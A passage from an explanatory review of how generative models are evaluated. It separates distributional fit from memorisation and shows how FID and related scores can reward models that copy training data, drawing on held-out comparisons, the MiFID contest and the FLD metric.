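# Evaluating Generative Models with Separate Tests of Distributional Fit and Memorisation

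## What are distributional fit and memorisation?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of real items and produces new items of the same kind. The items may be photographs, brain scans, sentences or rows in a table of patients. Distributional fit is how closely the model's output as a whole matches the source of the real items. Memorisation happens when the model retains particular items from the collection. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so evaluators need to measure them separately.

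The usual set-up starts from an unknown probability distribution, from which researchers have a finite number of real items. A hospital's patients, for instance, are a small sample of all the people who might have fallen ill nearby. Researchers split the real items into a training set (T), which the model learns from, and a held-out set (H), which is kept out of training. They then run the trained model as often as they like to produce a generated sample (G). Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use exactly these three sets because evaluators of many modern models have little to work with except the output.

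Two hypothetical programs show that fit and memorisation are separate properties. The first colours every pixel at random. Its images are almost certainly not copies of training photographs, but they look nothing like photographs. The second stores T and outputs a randomly chosen stored photograph whenever a user requests an image. Someone who looked only at G would find nothing wrong, because every image is sharp and the mix of subjects is right, but the user could have got the same images by copying T. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) use the same two extremes to distinguish "novelty", the absence of copies, from "fidelity", the quality and distributional accuracy of the output. They say that a model generalises when it has both.

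Real systems can come close to behaving like the replaying program. Diffusion models, a widely used family of image generators, learn by removing random noise from training images. Marion and Wu point out that the model that minimises this training objective produces near-exact copies of T. In their account, practical models avoid this mainly because training stops early enough, and the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of T.

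### Realism and coverage

Fit has two parts. Realism is whether individual generated items look like real ones, and coverage is whether G spans the whole range of real ones. A portrait generator that produces flawless pictures of men under forty, and of nobody else, has realism without coverage. One that produces smeared faces of every age and sex is closer to having coverage without realism. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, separated the two because a single score cannot show which has failed. Image researchers often call them fidelity and diversity, as Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) do in *Position*. In that usage, "fidelity" means realism alone, whereas Marion and Wu use it to mean the whole of fit.

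Measuring distributional fit or memorisation usually requires a distance between items. The nearest neighbour of an item in a given set is the member of that set at the smallest distance from it. For images, distance in raw pixels works badly. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) took 50,000 small photographs, shifted the frame by a pixel or more and looked up each shifted picture's nearest neighbour among the originals. A shift of two pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, was enough to bring up a different photograph. Researchers therefore tend to compare images in a feature space, passing each image through a pretrained neural network and measuring distance between the lists of numbers it outputs. Räisä and colleagues use a simpler method for tables, rescaling the numerical columns to a common spread and giving every category its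 own yes-or-no column.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, show how far realism and coverage can come apart. They compared brain scans from a diffusion model with real scans, in the feature space of a network that had learned from radiology images. The overall distance between the two sets was small, 0.073 against 0 for held-out real scans. For coverage they drew a neighbourhood around each real scan, reaching as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour, and counted the real scans with a generated scan inside. Only 38% had one. The individual scans were plausible and there was too little variety among them. (The paper's abstract attaches these figures to a set of real scans instead, which conflicts with its main text.)

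Poor coverage is easy to confuse with memorisation, since in both cases the model's outputs have too little variety. Meehan and colleagues separate them with an example in which the real data form two equal clusters. A model that reproduces one cluster's distribution perfectly but never generates the other misses half the data without copying any of it. A model that outputs random picks from the training set T covers both clusters in the right proportions, but all its outputs are copies.

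### Three senses of memorisation

The word "memorisation" covers three different facts about a model. They are reproduction, dependence and disclosure.

Reproduction means that the model outputs training items or near-duplicates of them. For example, a user might ask a recipe generator for a new soup and get a recipe copied word for word from a cookbook in T. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) documents reproduction in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million images, which produced near-copies of some of them when prompted with their captions.

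Papers define "near" differently. For text, *VaultGemma* (2025) prompts the model with 50 tokens (word fragments) from a training document and counts exact memorisation only if the model continues with exactly the next 50. For continuous data, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts a generated item as memorised if its squared distance to the closest training item is at most a fixed fraction of its squared distance to the second closest. This rule needs no absolute threshold, but it fails when T contains the same image twice, because a copy is then equally close to both. This gap is serious because models are far more likely to memorise duplicated images, which is why the Stable Diffusion study concentrated on them.

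Dependence means that the model's output would have been measurably different without a particular item. Imagine a village of 100 households in which 99 earn 30,000 a year and one earns 3 million. The average is 59,700, and without the rich household it is 30,000. The published average is nobody's income, yet it depends heavily on one household. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, turn this idea into a score for each training item xᵢ:

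M(i) = log P(xᵢ | T) − log P(xᵢ | T without xᵢ)

Here P is the probability density that the training procedure assigns to the item, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 0 means that removing the item from T doesn't change this density. A score of 10 means that the density is about 22,000 times higher when the item is in T. Calculating the score exactly would require retraining for every item, so van den Burg and Williams instead leave out random groups of items and average over several rounds.

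They distinguish this dependence from ordinary overfitting, in which a model trained for too long does worse on new data in general. The dependence is local, so one model can generalise well where data are plentiful and rely on a single training item where they are sparse. A bell curve fitted to thousands of heights hardly changes when one person is removed, unless that person is an outlier, whereas a more flexible model's shape in some region may depend entirely on one observation. The items with high scores in their experiments were not always unusual, and some of the memorisation occurred early in training.

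Disclosure means that someone who sees the generated data can infer something about a particular training item. Suppose a clinic publishes an artificial patient table in which several patients are in their nineties and come from a hamlet with only one resident of that age. A neighbour may conclude that this resident attends the clinic, even though none of the rows is her record. The standard form of this attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set T.

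The three senses overlap but are not the same. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that a successful extraction shows that the text was in T, but a model may never print a text that was in T, even though an attacker can sometimes infer that it was there. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, similarly separate dependence from reproduction. They note that an overfit model depends on its training images, but only copying places generated images on top of them.

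A result about one sense of memorisation does not automatically transfer to another, even when both are scored in similar ways. *TRAP* (2026) argues, fairly as far as the arithmetic goes, that most definitions of memorisation in language models, and most attacks on them, compare the model's probability for a text with a reference value, so an attack score is also a memorisation score. But VaultGemma, for example, is a language model trained with differential privacy, which provably limits how much any one training example can affect the model. That guarantee concerns dependence, whereas the test for 50-token continuations measures reproduction. The test found no reproduction in VaultGemma and detectable amounts in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

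Whichever sense is meant, an evaluator has to allow for chance, since some generated items will be close to training items just because they come from a similar source. A null hypothesis is the statement that a statistical test assumes until the data contradict it. In Majhi and Bagchi's test of a whole model, the null hypothesis is that T and H are interchangeable once G is fixed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Majhi and Bagchi calculate it by shuffling the labels "training" and "held-out" many times. If G is closer to the true T than to the relabelled T in all of 199 shuffles, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. A large p-value does not rule out copying, because a test on few items can miss it.

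### The likelihood of held-out data

Statisticians have long checked for overfitting by computing the likelihood of data that the model did not learn from. The likelihood of a set of items is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to them. Researchers usually report its logarithm, averaged over items.

Meehan and colleagues illustrate the check with the kernel density estimator, a very simple generative model. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every training point and averages them. For n training points x₁ to xₙ in d dimensions and bumps of width σ, the density at a point x is

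q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

To sample from the model, one picks a training point at random and adds noise of size σ. The width σ is the only parameter to choose, and training likelihood cannot be used to choose it. At a training point, that point's own bump contributes 1/(n(2πσ²)^(d/2)) to the density. This contribution goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. With 2,000 points in the plane, it is 0.8 at σ = 0.01 and 80 at σ = 0.001. Maximising the likelihood of the training set T therefore pushes σ towards zero, where the model only reproduces the points in T.

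The likelihood of held-out points instead falls when the bumps become very narrow. For a point 0.05 from its nearest training point, the log-density cannot exceed about −5 at width 0.01, or about −1,238 at width 0.001, because the exponential term shrinks much faster than the bumps grow in height. Very wide bumps also lower the held-out likelihood, since they spread probability over empty space, so it peaks at an intermediate width. Meehan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A width of 0.01 in effect resampled T, 0.13 was close to the best, and 0.5 blurred the crescents. The gap between training and held-out likelihood, which textbooks often recommend watching, kept shrinking as the bumps widened, so it exposes copying but not a poor fit.

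Removing a training point from this estimator makes it a held-out point and lowers the log-density there. The size of this drop is van den Burg and Williams's score, which grows without limit as the width shrinks unless T contains a duplicate of the point.

Most modern models do not allow the check in this form. Generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real items from generated ones, have no density to evaluate. Variational autoencoders, which compress items into short codes and decode them, give only a lower bound on the likelihood. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) note in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* that the same is often true of diffusion models. A bound can be too loose to help. When Meehan and colleagues trained twenty variational autoencoders of different sizes on handwritten digits, the gap computed from the bound did not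 respond to overfitting or underfitting.

Likelihood can mislead even when it is available. Theis and colleagues take a good model p and build a new one that outputs noise 99 times in 100 and samples from p the rest of the time. The new density is never less than 0.01 × p, so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61. The log-likelihoods of competing models of small colour images can differ by thousands, so this loss is too small to notice, although almost every image is now noise. The same bound holds if copies of T replace the noise. Held-out likelihood can therefore miss a model that copies 99 times in 100, although it detects one that only copies, as the kernel example shows.

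Likelihood is still useful. Theis and colleagues observe that the noisy mixture would still do well at filling in missing pixels or classifying images, because p dominates the calculation for any real image. Likelihood measures how well a model accounts for the data it is given, which is separate from the quality of the images it generates. The two can still conflict in recent diffusion models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihood often have slightly worse Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of the distance between real and generated images. This trade-off is probably avoidable. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) describes a method that starts each image with a model tuned for appearance, switches partway to one tuned for likelihood,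 and does well on both.

Some researchers have tried to estimate a model's likelihood from its samples alone, by fitting a kernel density estimator to G and scoring held-out data under it. Theis and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits. Real digits, used in place of a perfect model's output, scored 243. A model that could output only 10,000 fixed images, each an average of similar training digits, scored 313, though its true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

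## Why can one score not tell a good model from a copier?

Most modern image generators give no usable likelihood, so researchers score them on their output alone. They most often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program that only replays its training images gets an excellent FID and does well on most other scores that researchers can compute from a modest sample.

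### What FID measures

To compute FID, an evaluator passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier that learned from the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. For each image the evaluator keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before it chooses a label. Two summaries then stand in for each set of images: the mean μ of these features, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for the real images and g for the generated ones,

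FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe the geometry behind the formula. If each set of features is replaced by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance, FID is the average squared distance that points must travel to turn one Gaussian into the other by the cheapest route.

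With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is the height of a town's adults, which has mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm. The training set T contains 1,000 of these adults and happens to have mean 170.3 and standard deviation 9.8. The held-out set H contains another 1,000, with mean 169.8 and standard deviation 10.1. A good model has learned a slightly inaccurate distribution, with mean 171 and standard deviation 9.5. A copier outputs heights drawn from T.

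The copier scores 0 against T, and the honest model scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Against H, the copier scores 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 and the honest model scores 1.2² + 0.6² = 1.80. The honest model still scores worse on held-out people because T and H come from the same town and have nearly the same mean and spread.

A generator can score well without even storing T. One that outputs only the heights 160 and 180, equally often, has mean 170 and standard deviation 10, so its distance from the town's true distribution is exactly 0. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) makes the general point that FID compares only means and covariances, so a value of 0 does not guarantee that two distributions are the same.

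### Replaying the training set beat a real model

*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small colour photographs for training. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) and compared its scores with those of the training set itself, treated as if a model had generated it. H was a set of test images that the GAN had never seen. The table also includes the Inception Score, an older measure that is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels cover many classes, and a "CNN divergence", which measures how easily a neural network can separate real images from generated ones.

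| Measure | GAN | Replay of T |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against T (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against H (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against T (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| CNN divergence against H (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The GAN has the same FID on T and H, as one would hope from a model that generalises. The replay's FID is about ten times worse on H than on T, but still nearly seven times better than the GAN's.

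In another experiment, they asked how many images a program must store to beat a well-trained GAN on small ImageNet pictures. It needed 32 images to beat the GAN's Inception Score and 1,024 to beat its FID. The GAN could probably produce at least 100,000 visibly different images, so FID gave little credit for variety. The covariance matrix of 1,024 images cannot have full rank, because FID uses 2,048-dimensional features.

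These results are several years old and the GAN was weak by later standards, but the problem persists with better generators. Jiralerspong and colleagues point out that the usual protocol compares 50,000 generated images with the training set T, so a "copycat" that outputs T gets a perfect FID of 0. When they scored the copycat against test images, it still had a better FID than the best models of 2023.

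### Why a modest sample cannot expose a replay

Other metrics share this problem with FID. Gulrajani and colleagues' argument covers any distance D between distributions, provided evaluators can always estimate D to within some error ε from m generated items.

Suppose a rich model, one that can produce an enormous variety of images, generates m² images and stores them. A replaying program then outputs images picked at random from the store. With m = 1,000, the store contains a million images.

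If we draw m images from the replaying program, the store is large enough that the draw contains no repeats about 61% of the time. Such a draw is a set of m images from the rich model, so the evaluator cannot detect the store from it, and the estimate must be the same for both programs. If that estimate is within ε of the true distance for each program, the two true distances differ by less than 2ε. So either the estimate is sometimes badly wrong, or D is nearly the same for a rich distribution and a finite replay of it.

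Here the rich model is the real distribution, whose distance from itself is 0, and the store is T. For 50,000 training images, the argument covers any distance that can be estimated from about 224 generated images. FID needs far more, so this version of the argument does not cover it.

Evaluators estimate a model's FID from a sample of its images, and they trust a sample of 50,000. They must then accept that 50,000 images from a perfect model would score close to 0. But the training set T is itself a sample of 50,000 images from the real distribution, so a model that replays T scores about as well as a perfect model would, up to a sampling error that evaluators already ignore.

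Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that a useful benchmark needs a distance that can only be estimated with a sample larger than T. A model can "outperform training set memorization" on such a distance, which they define as being closer to the real distribution than T is. Large generated samples are practical, because a GAN trained on 50,000 images can produce 50 million in reasonable time. But if the real distribution contains something like 10⁵⁰ different images, no sample can show that a model covers all of them.

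### A score that needs millions of images

Their candidate is a neural network divergence. The evaluator trains a fresh network, the critic, to give high values to real held-out images and low values to generated ones, and uses the gap between them as the score. A large gap means the two sets are easy to separate. The version in the table above, the CNN divergence, uses a small convolutional network, a type suited to images. It trains for 100,000 steps on 256 generated images at a time, about 25 million in all.

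Copying raises this score because the critic can memorise the copied images. If G consists of 50,000 stored images, the critic sees each one about 500 times during training and learns to recognise it. This doesn't happen when a model generates new images each time. On small ImageNet images, a program would have to store over a million images to beat the GAN on this score, or 32,768 with a critic a quarter as wide. It would need only 1,024 to beat the GAN on FID.

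The critic also trains on the held-out images many times, however, so it can memorise them too, which inflates every model's score. To check whether this changes the ranking, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs and scored each against 10,000 held-out images and against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. Repeated evaluations of one GAN varied by only about 0.5%. The researchers warn that the values depend on the critic's exact design, so results from different implementations are not comparable.

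A bigger problem appears in the comparison of model families on CIFAR-10. The GAN scored 12.97, the replay of T scored 14.62, PixelCNN++, which generates an image pixel by pixel, scored 16.17, and a variational autoencoder scored 18.11. Two models that were not replaying T therefore did worse than a copier. The GAN had an advantage because its training objective closely resembles the divergence. A bad score can come from copying or from poor images, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

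Thanh-Tung and Tran fooled a critic-based score with a generator that stored 1,000 handwritten digits, picked from them at random and added fresh noise each time. With the strongest noise they tried, which left the digits recognisable, it scored much better than a noiseless replay of all 60,000 training digits. Because of the noise, the critic never receives exactly the same picture twice, so the output seems varied. Their critic was a plain fully connected network, which may be easier to mislead than a convolutional one, and the effect was small when they tested real GANs.

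Their fix is to generate a fixed set of 60,000 items once and train the critic only on those. More noise then worsens the score, as it should. But the fixed set makes copying harder to detect, which was part of the reason for using a large sample. A program that outputs each of the 60,000 training digits once would give the critic a perfectly good sample from the real distribution, with no repeats to exploit.

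### FID in recent diffusion models

FID can fall while a model is copying its training images. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained diffusion models of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on twelve ImageNet subsets of 10 to 100,000 images. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

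With few training images, nearly everything the models produced was a copy. FID nevertheless improved as the training set grew, because a larger set of copied images covers more of the real distribution. Copying stopped at a certain training set size, which was larger for bigger models. Just beyond that size, FID rose to a local peak, where the images were new but blurred. With still more data, the images became sharper and FID fell again. A researcher using FID to compare a model from just before the peak with one at the peak would choose the copier.

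*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure because a model can improve its FID by reproducing the reference images. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that FID falls as duplicates accumulate in MRI data.

FID can also get worse while individual images get better. Lee and Kim varied the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. More steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preference, but raised FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. About two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single object. The extra steps moved the output further towards simple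 pictures than COCO's photographs are.

### Models that score better than real photographs

On the standard ImageNet benchmark at 256 × 256 pixels, generators now score better than real photographs. Evaluators compare 50,000 generated images with the training set using FID, where lower is better. On the same comparison, 50,000 real validation images score 1.68. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 1.11, *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports 1.09, and *GenFirst* (2026) reports 0.988.

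Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, reached an FID of 0.72 by training on the Fréchet distance directly. Researchers had long thought this impractical, because a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images and a training step handles about 1,000. Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the mean and covariance over many recent batches, but compute gradients only through the current batch. When they estimated the distance from a single batch instead, FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

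To see whether the gain was real, they measured the same distance in six feature spaces, including Inception's. In each space they divided the generated images' distance from T by the validation images' distance from T. They then averaged the six ratios, so real validation images score 1 by definition. The table gives their results for one large generator, pMF-H.

| Images | FID | Average ratio over six feature spaces |
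|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H before the extra training | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H trained on Inception features | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H trained on three feature spaces | 0.77 | 1.89 |

The generator with the lowest FID was, on average, almost five times as far from the training set as real photographs were. Yang and colleagues also found that their lowest-FID model did not produce the best-looking images, and that people preferred real photographs to images from even the strongest generator they tested.

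None of this shows that the models copied. The extra training used only the means and covariances of T, and the generator saw no real images during it. An FID of 0.72 means that the output matches the mean and covariance of T more closely than fresh photographs do, and a model can achieve that by fitting those statistics, by copying, or by both. The six-space average cannot distinguish these cases either. Every ratio in it measures distance from T, so a replay of T would score close to 0, far better than the 1.00 of real photographs.

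Training a model on a score also teaches it to exploit the score's gaps. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. They froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that lowered FID when added to every image. The pattern cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible artefacts. They observed the same thing in ordinary training on Inception features. Over 25,000 steps, the Fréchet distance in Inception's feature space improved by 29.4%, while the distance in the feature space of CLIP, a network that links images to text, worsened by 8.5%.

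Training of this kind is now common enough that some papers mention when they have not used it. The title of the paper with FID 1.11 includes "without Fréchet Losses", and *GenFirst* describes its model as the first diffusion model to reach an FID below 1.0 without a Fréchet loss. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compares several such methods. Its best six-space average, 1.45, came from a variant that did not optimise a Fréchet distance.

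### Adding a penalty for copying

An obvious reply is to keep the single score and add a penalty for copies. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, tried this in a public contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and submitted programs to generate 10,000 new ones. Each program had nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions, and the top five teams won $2,000 each.

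The organisers ranked entries by a memorisation-informed FID (MiFID). For each generated image they found the most similar training image in a feature space and took 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when the two feature lists point the same way. The average of these values over G is the memorisation distance s. The score is then

MiFID = FID × 1/(s + ε) if s is below a threshold τ, and MiFID = FID otherwise,

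where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With τ = 0.2, for instance, an entry with FID 10 and s = 0.1 ends up with about 100, and an honest entry with FID 20 and s = 0.25 keeps its 20.

The organisers expected cheating and found a lot of it. They read the code of the top 1,000 submissions and sorted the copying by method. Some entrants cropped, blended or added noise to training photographs. Others trained a network to map each code in a list to a particular photograph, or ran the photographs through an autoencoder so that the slight damage from compression would help them escape the penalty. The most elaborate entries were "memorization GANs", which looked like ordinary GANs but had a judging network that learned only to recognise the training photographs, so the generator learned to reproduce them. Copying entries had the best plain FIDs in the contest. The memorisation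 GANs were among the top performers, and the organisers banned them after a long debate.

Bai and colleagues estimate that the MiFID penalty made this review about five times faster, but it did not replace it. The organisers set τ after the contest, at the value that best separated entries they had already labelled as honest or copying. Even so, some honest entries fell below τ and their teams could appeal, while some copiers stayed above it and were caught only through code review. Bai and colleagues recommend MiFID for competitions, not as a general replacement for FID.

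A copier can avoid the penalty partly because s is an average over G. Suppose a quarter of a program's output is exact copies, with distance 0, and the rest has an average distance of 0.28. Then s is 0.21, just above the example threshold, so the program is not penalised for its 2,500 copied photographs.

Bai and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.95 between FID and memorisation distance across 500 legitimate entries. Models with better FIDs produced images closer to T. Bai and colleagues interpret this as widespread unintentional memorisation, but any model whose dogs become more realistic will move closer to real dogs in general, including the training dogs. They concede that some correlation is to be expected, but the correlation persisted among the top 100 entries, where they argue it should have vanished because people could hardly tell the images apart in quality. Without distances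 to a held-out set, the correlation does not show whether the models memorised T or only became more realistic.

The choice of network also affected the rankings. The public leaderboard used Inception features, and the final ranking used another classifier, NASNet. Among the 500 legitimate entries, a typical entry moved about 95 places between the two FID rankings, and the two top fives shared only one entry.

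### One number from three properties

The Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) of Jiralerspong and colleagues builds the penalty into a likelihood. It resembles the kernel density estimator but puts the bumps on the generated items. The calculation has four steps.

1. Map all images in T, H and G to a feature space.
2. Place a Gaussian bump on each generated image, with its own width, and average the bumps into a density.
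3. Choose the widths that make the images in T as likely as possible. If a generated image is a copy of a training image, the best choice is an extremely narrow bump on top of it.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of H under this density, multiply it by −100/d, where d is the number of features, and subtract a constant so that a perfect generator scores about 0. Lower is better.

Copies worsen the score because their narrow bumps give almost no probability to held-out images. Unrealistic images worsen it because their bumps lie far from the held-out images, and gaps in coverage worsen it because they leave some held-out images without a bump nearby. A program that only copies gets a very bad score, but it does not get a very bad FID.

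Partial copying raises FLD much less than copying every item does. If half of G consists of copies and their bumps contribute nothing, the density at a typical held-out image falls by about half, provided the other bumps keep their widths. The log-likelihood then falls by log 2, or 0.69, and with 1,000 features FLD rises by only about 0.07. The two best ImageNet models that Jiralerspong and colleagues tested differ by 1.43. Their experiments are consistent with this rough calculation: realism affected FLD more than coverage, and coverage more than novelty, except when every item was a copy. They defend this order by arguing that a model that sometimes copies is still useful if it also produces new images. That is reasonable for an image generator, but a hospital that wants to publish artificial patient records would probably put novelty first.

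Jiralerspong and colleagues therefore report a second number, the generalisation gap, which is the FLD measured on T minus the FLD measured on H. A negative gap means that G fits the training images better than the held-out ones. On ImageNet, the model with the best FLD, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at 1.98, also had the largest negative gap, −0.99. The model with the worst FLD, 11.55, had a gap of −0.53. The best model on CIFAR-10 also had the largest negative gap. The procedure tunes the bumps on T, so it favours T to some extent for every model. Jiralerspong and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 overfitting benign, but readers could not detect the gap from the FLD alone.

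Nishankar and colleagues avoid the problem by not combining their measures into one score. In their study of generated brain scans, they replaced 10%, 30% and 50% of the generated set with near-duplicates of real scans, and their memorisation rate was 10.8%, 30.8% and 50.6%. As the share of near-duplicates rose, the distance from the real scans shrank and coverage grew, so two of the three measures improved because of the copying. A single score made from all three could have risen, fallen or stayed level, depending on the weights.

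## What does a held-out split contribute?

A held-out set (H) has three uses. It shows how far apart two real samples fall by chance, provides a comparison for the training set (T) in a copying test, and allows a final check on a model already chosen. The same records can serve the first two uses at once, but they cannot provide the final check if anyone has used them to choose the model.

### How far apart two real samples fall

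The held-out reference value is the value a metric takes when H stands in for the generated sample (G). It shows how much mismatch to expect from sampling alone, since two random samples from one population never match exactly. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, split Adult, a table of 48,842 people from US census data, into two random halves. The total variation distance (TVD) between the age distributions of the two halves was 2.7%, where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. A generator whose ages lie 2.7% from T therefore matches T's ages about as well as a fresh set of real people would. Platzer and Reutterer divide G's distance from T by H's distance from T. They aim for a ratio of 1 and read anything lower as a sign that G fits chance features of T.

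The reference value depends on sample size. *CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) measured the average TVD between the full Adult training table and real samples of three sizes drawn from it.

| Rows in the real sample | Single columns | Pairs of columns |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.061 |
| 4,000 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

AIM, an established generator that builds tables from noisy counts, scored 0.029 on single columns with 1,000 generated rows. It seems to beat real data when compared with the 300-row reference, but it is slightly worse when compared with the correct one.

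Platzer and Reutterer's ratio has a mismatch of this kind. They generated 50,000 rows from every model, but H had 24,421 rows for Adult. The noise in a TVD is roughly proportional to √(1/n_T + 1/n), where n_T is the size of T and n is the size of the sample being compared. A perfect generator would therefore score about 0.86 on Adult, and about 0.75 on their smallest dataset, where H had 6,165 rows. Generating as many rows as H contains would restore 1 as the target.

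A generator can score below the reference without copying. One version of Nnona's generator scored 0.016 with 1,000 rows, against 0.026 for real rows, and none of its rows copied a training row. The generator's last step picks rows from a surplus until their totals match noisy counts from T, which removes most of the sampling variation.

### A comparison set for copying

The model never saw H, so the distance from G to H shows how much resemblance to expect without copying. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) uses this comparison for handwritten digits, measuring the distance from each generated digit to the nearest training digit and to the nearest test digit. The two sets of distances differed no more than two real samples do. The comparison used Inception's feature space and, according to the paper, would miss rare copies that lie equally close to test digits there.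 A separate pixel scan found no duplicates.

### Choosing a model and judging it

Suppose a training run saves 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 10 on a measure where lower is better. If each measurement on H has a random error with standard deviation 0.5, the lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 9.1. If a researcher picks that version and reports its score, its apparent advantage is due to luck, and its score on new data would average 10.

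Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, tested an image generator with an adjustable setting. For each of 1,000 image categories, they found the setting with the best average score on a quality such as realism and compared that score with a baseline's. The new generator scored higher than the baseline in about 70% of categories. But the best of just three settings, each no better than the baseline, would score higher 75% of the time if the errors were independent. Falkiewicz and colleagues correctly state that the comparison is neither a held-out estimate nor evidence of statistical significance, because they chose the setting and judged it on the same samples.

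A copying score also stops being an independent test once researchers use it to select a model. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used FID and similarity to the training images to select its models of early embryos. It then presented the similarity scores of 50 images per model and setting as a sign that the models had not memorised T. Fifty images is also a small sample. If 2% of a model's output were copies, a sample of 50 would contain none 36% of the time.

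Another choice is when to stop training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracks the loss, the model's error on its training task, for 1,024 held-out pairs of images and captions, and suggests stopping when it diverges from the training loss. Once those pairs have been used to decide when to stop, their loss is no longer an independent check. Selecting the version that best matches H also pulls G slightly towards the peculiarities of H, which makes a preference for T harder to detect. The usual remedy is to make every choice using a third portion of the data, the validation set, and to use H once at the end.

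### Random, curated and unequal splits

A random split ensures that T and H differ only by chance. An official test set may differ from T in other ways, because its makers have often filtered it. Majhi and Bagchi ran several copying tests on 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. They first used CIFAR-10's official test images as H, then replaced them with randomly selected unused training images for the models that had any. One test flagged 12 of the 24 models before the change and 10 after it. Another flagged 4 and then 2, and a third flagged 7 both times.

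Researchers can balance a random split without harm. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves with the same mix of classes. In *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) split their brain measurements 80/20, with the same mix of ages and sexes on both sides.

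After an unequal split such as 80/20, even a model that has not memorised its training data produces outputs whose nearest real neighbour is in T about 80% of the time, because T is four times as dense. Whitbread and colleagues therefore shrink both sets to the same number of people in each age and sex group before measuring distances. Nnona compares the 6,513 test rows of Adult with a random 6,513 of the 26,048 training rows. Evaluators can also keep the unequal sets and adjust the expected share to match the split.

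Even in a random split, the training and held-out data can differ by chance. Nnona tested 14 generators on one split of the Adult dataset with a distance-based membership inference attack. All 14 scored between 0.484 and 0.494, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, including one that worked from the column names alone. Nnona attributes this shared deviation to the split and the statistic. Repeating the evaluation on several random splits would show how much of it comes from the split.

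### Duplicates across the split

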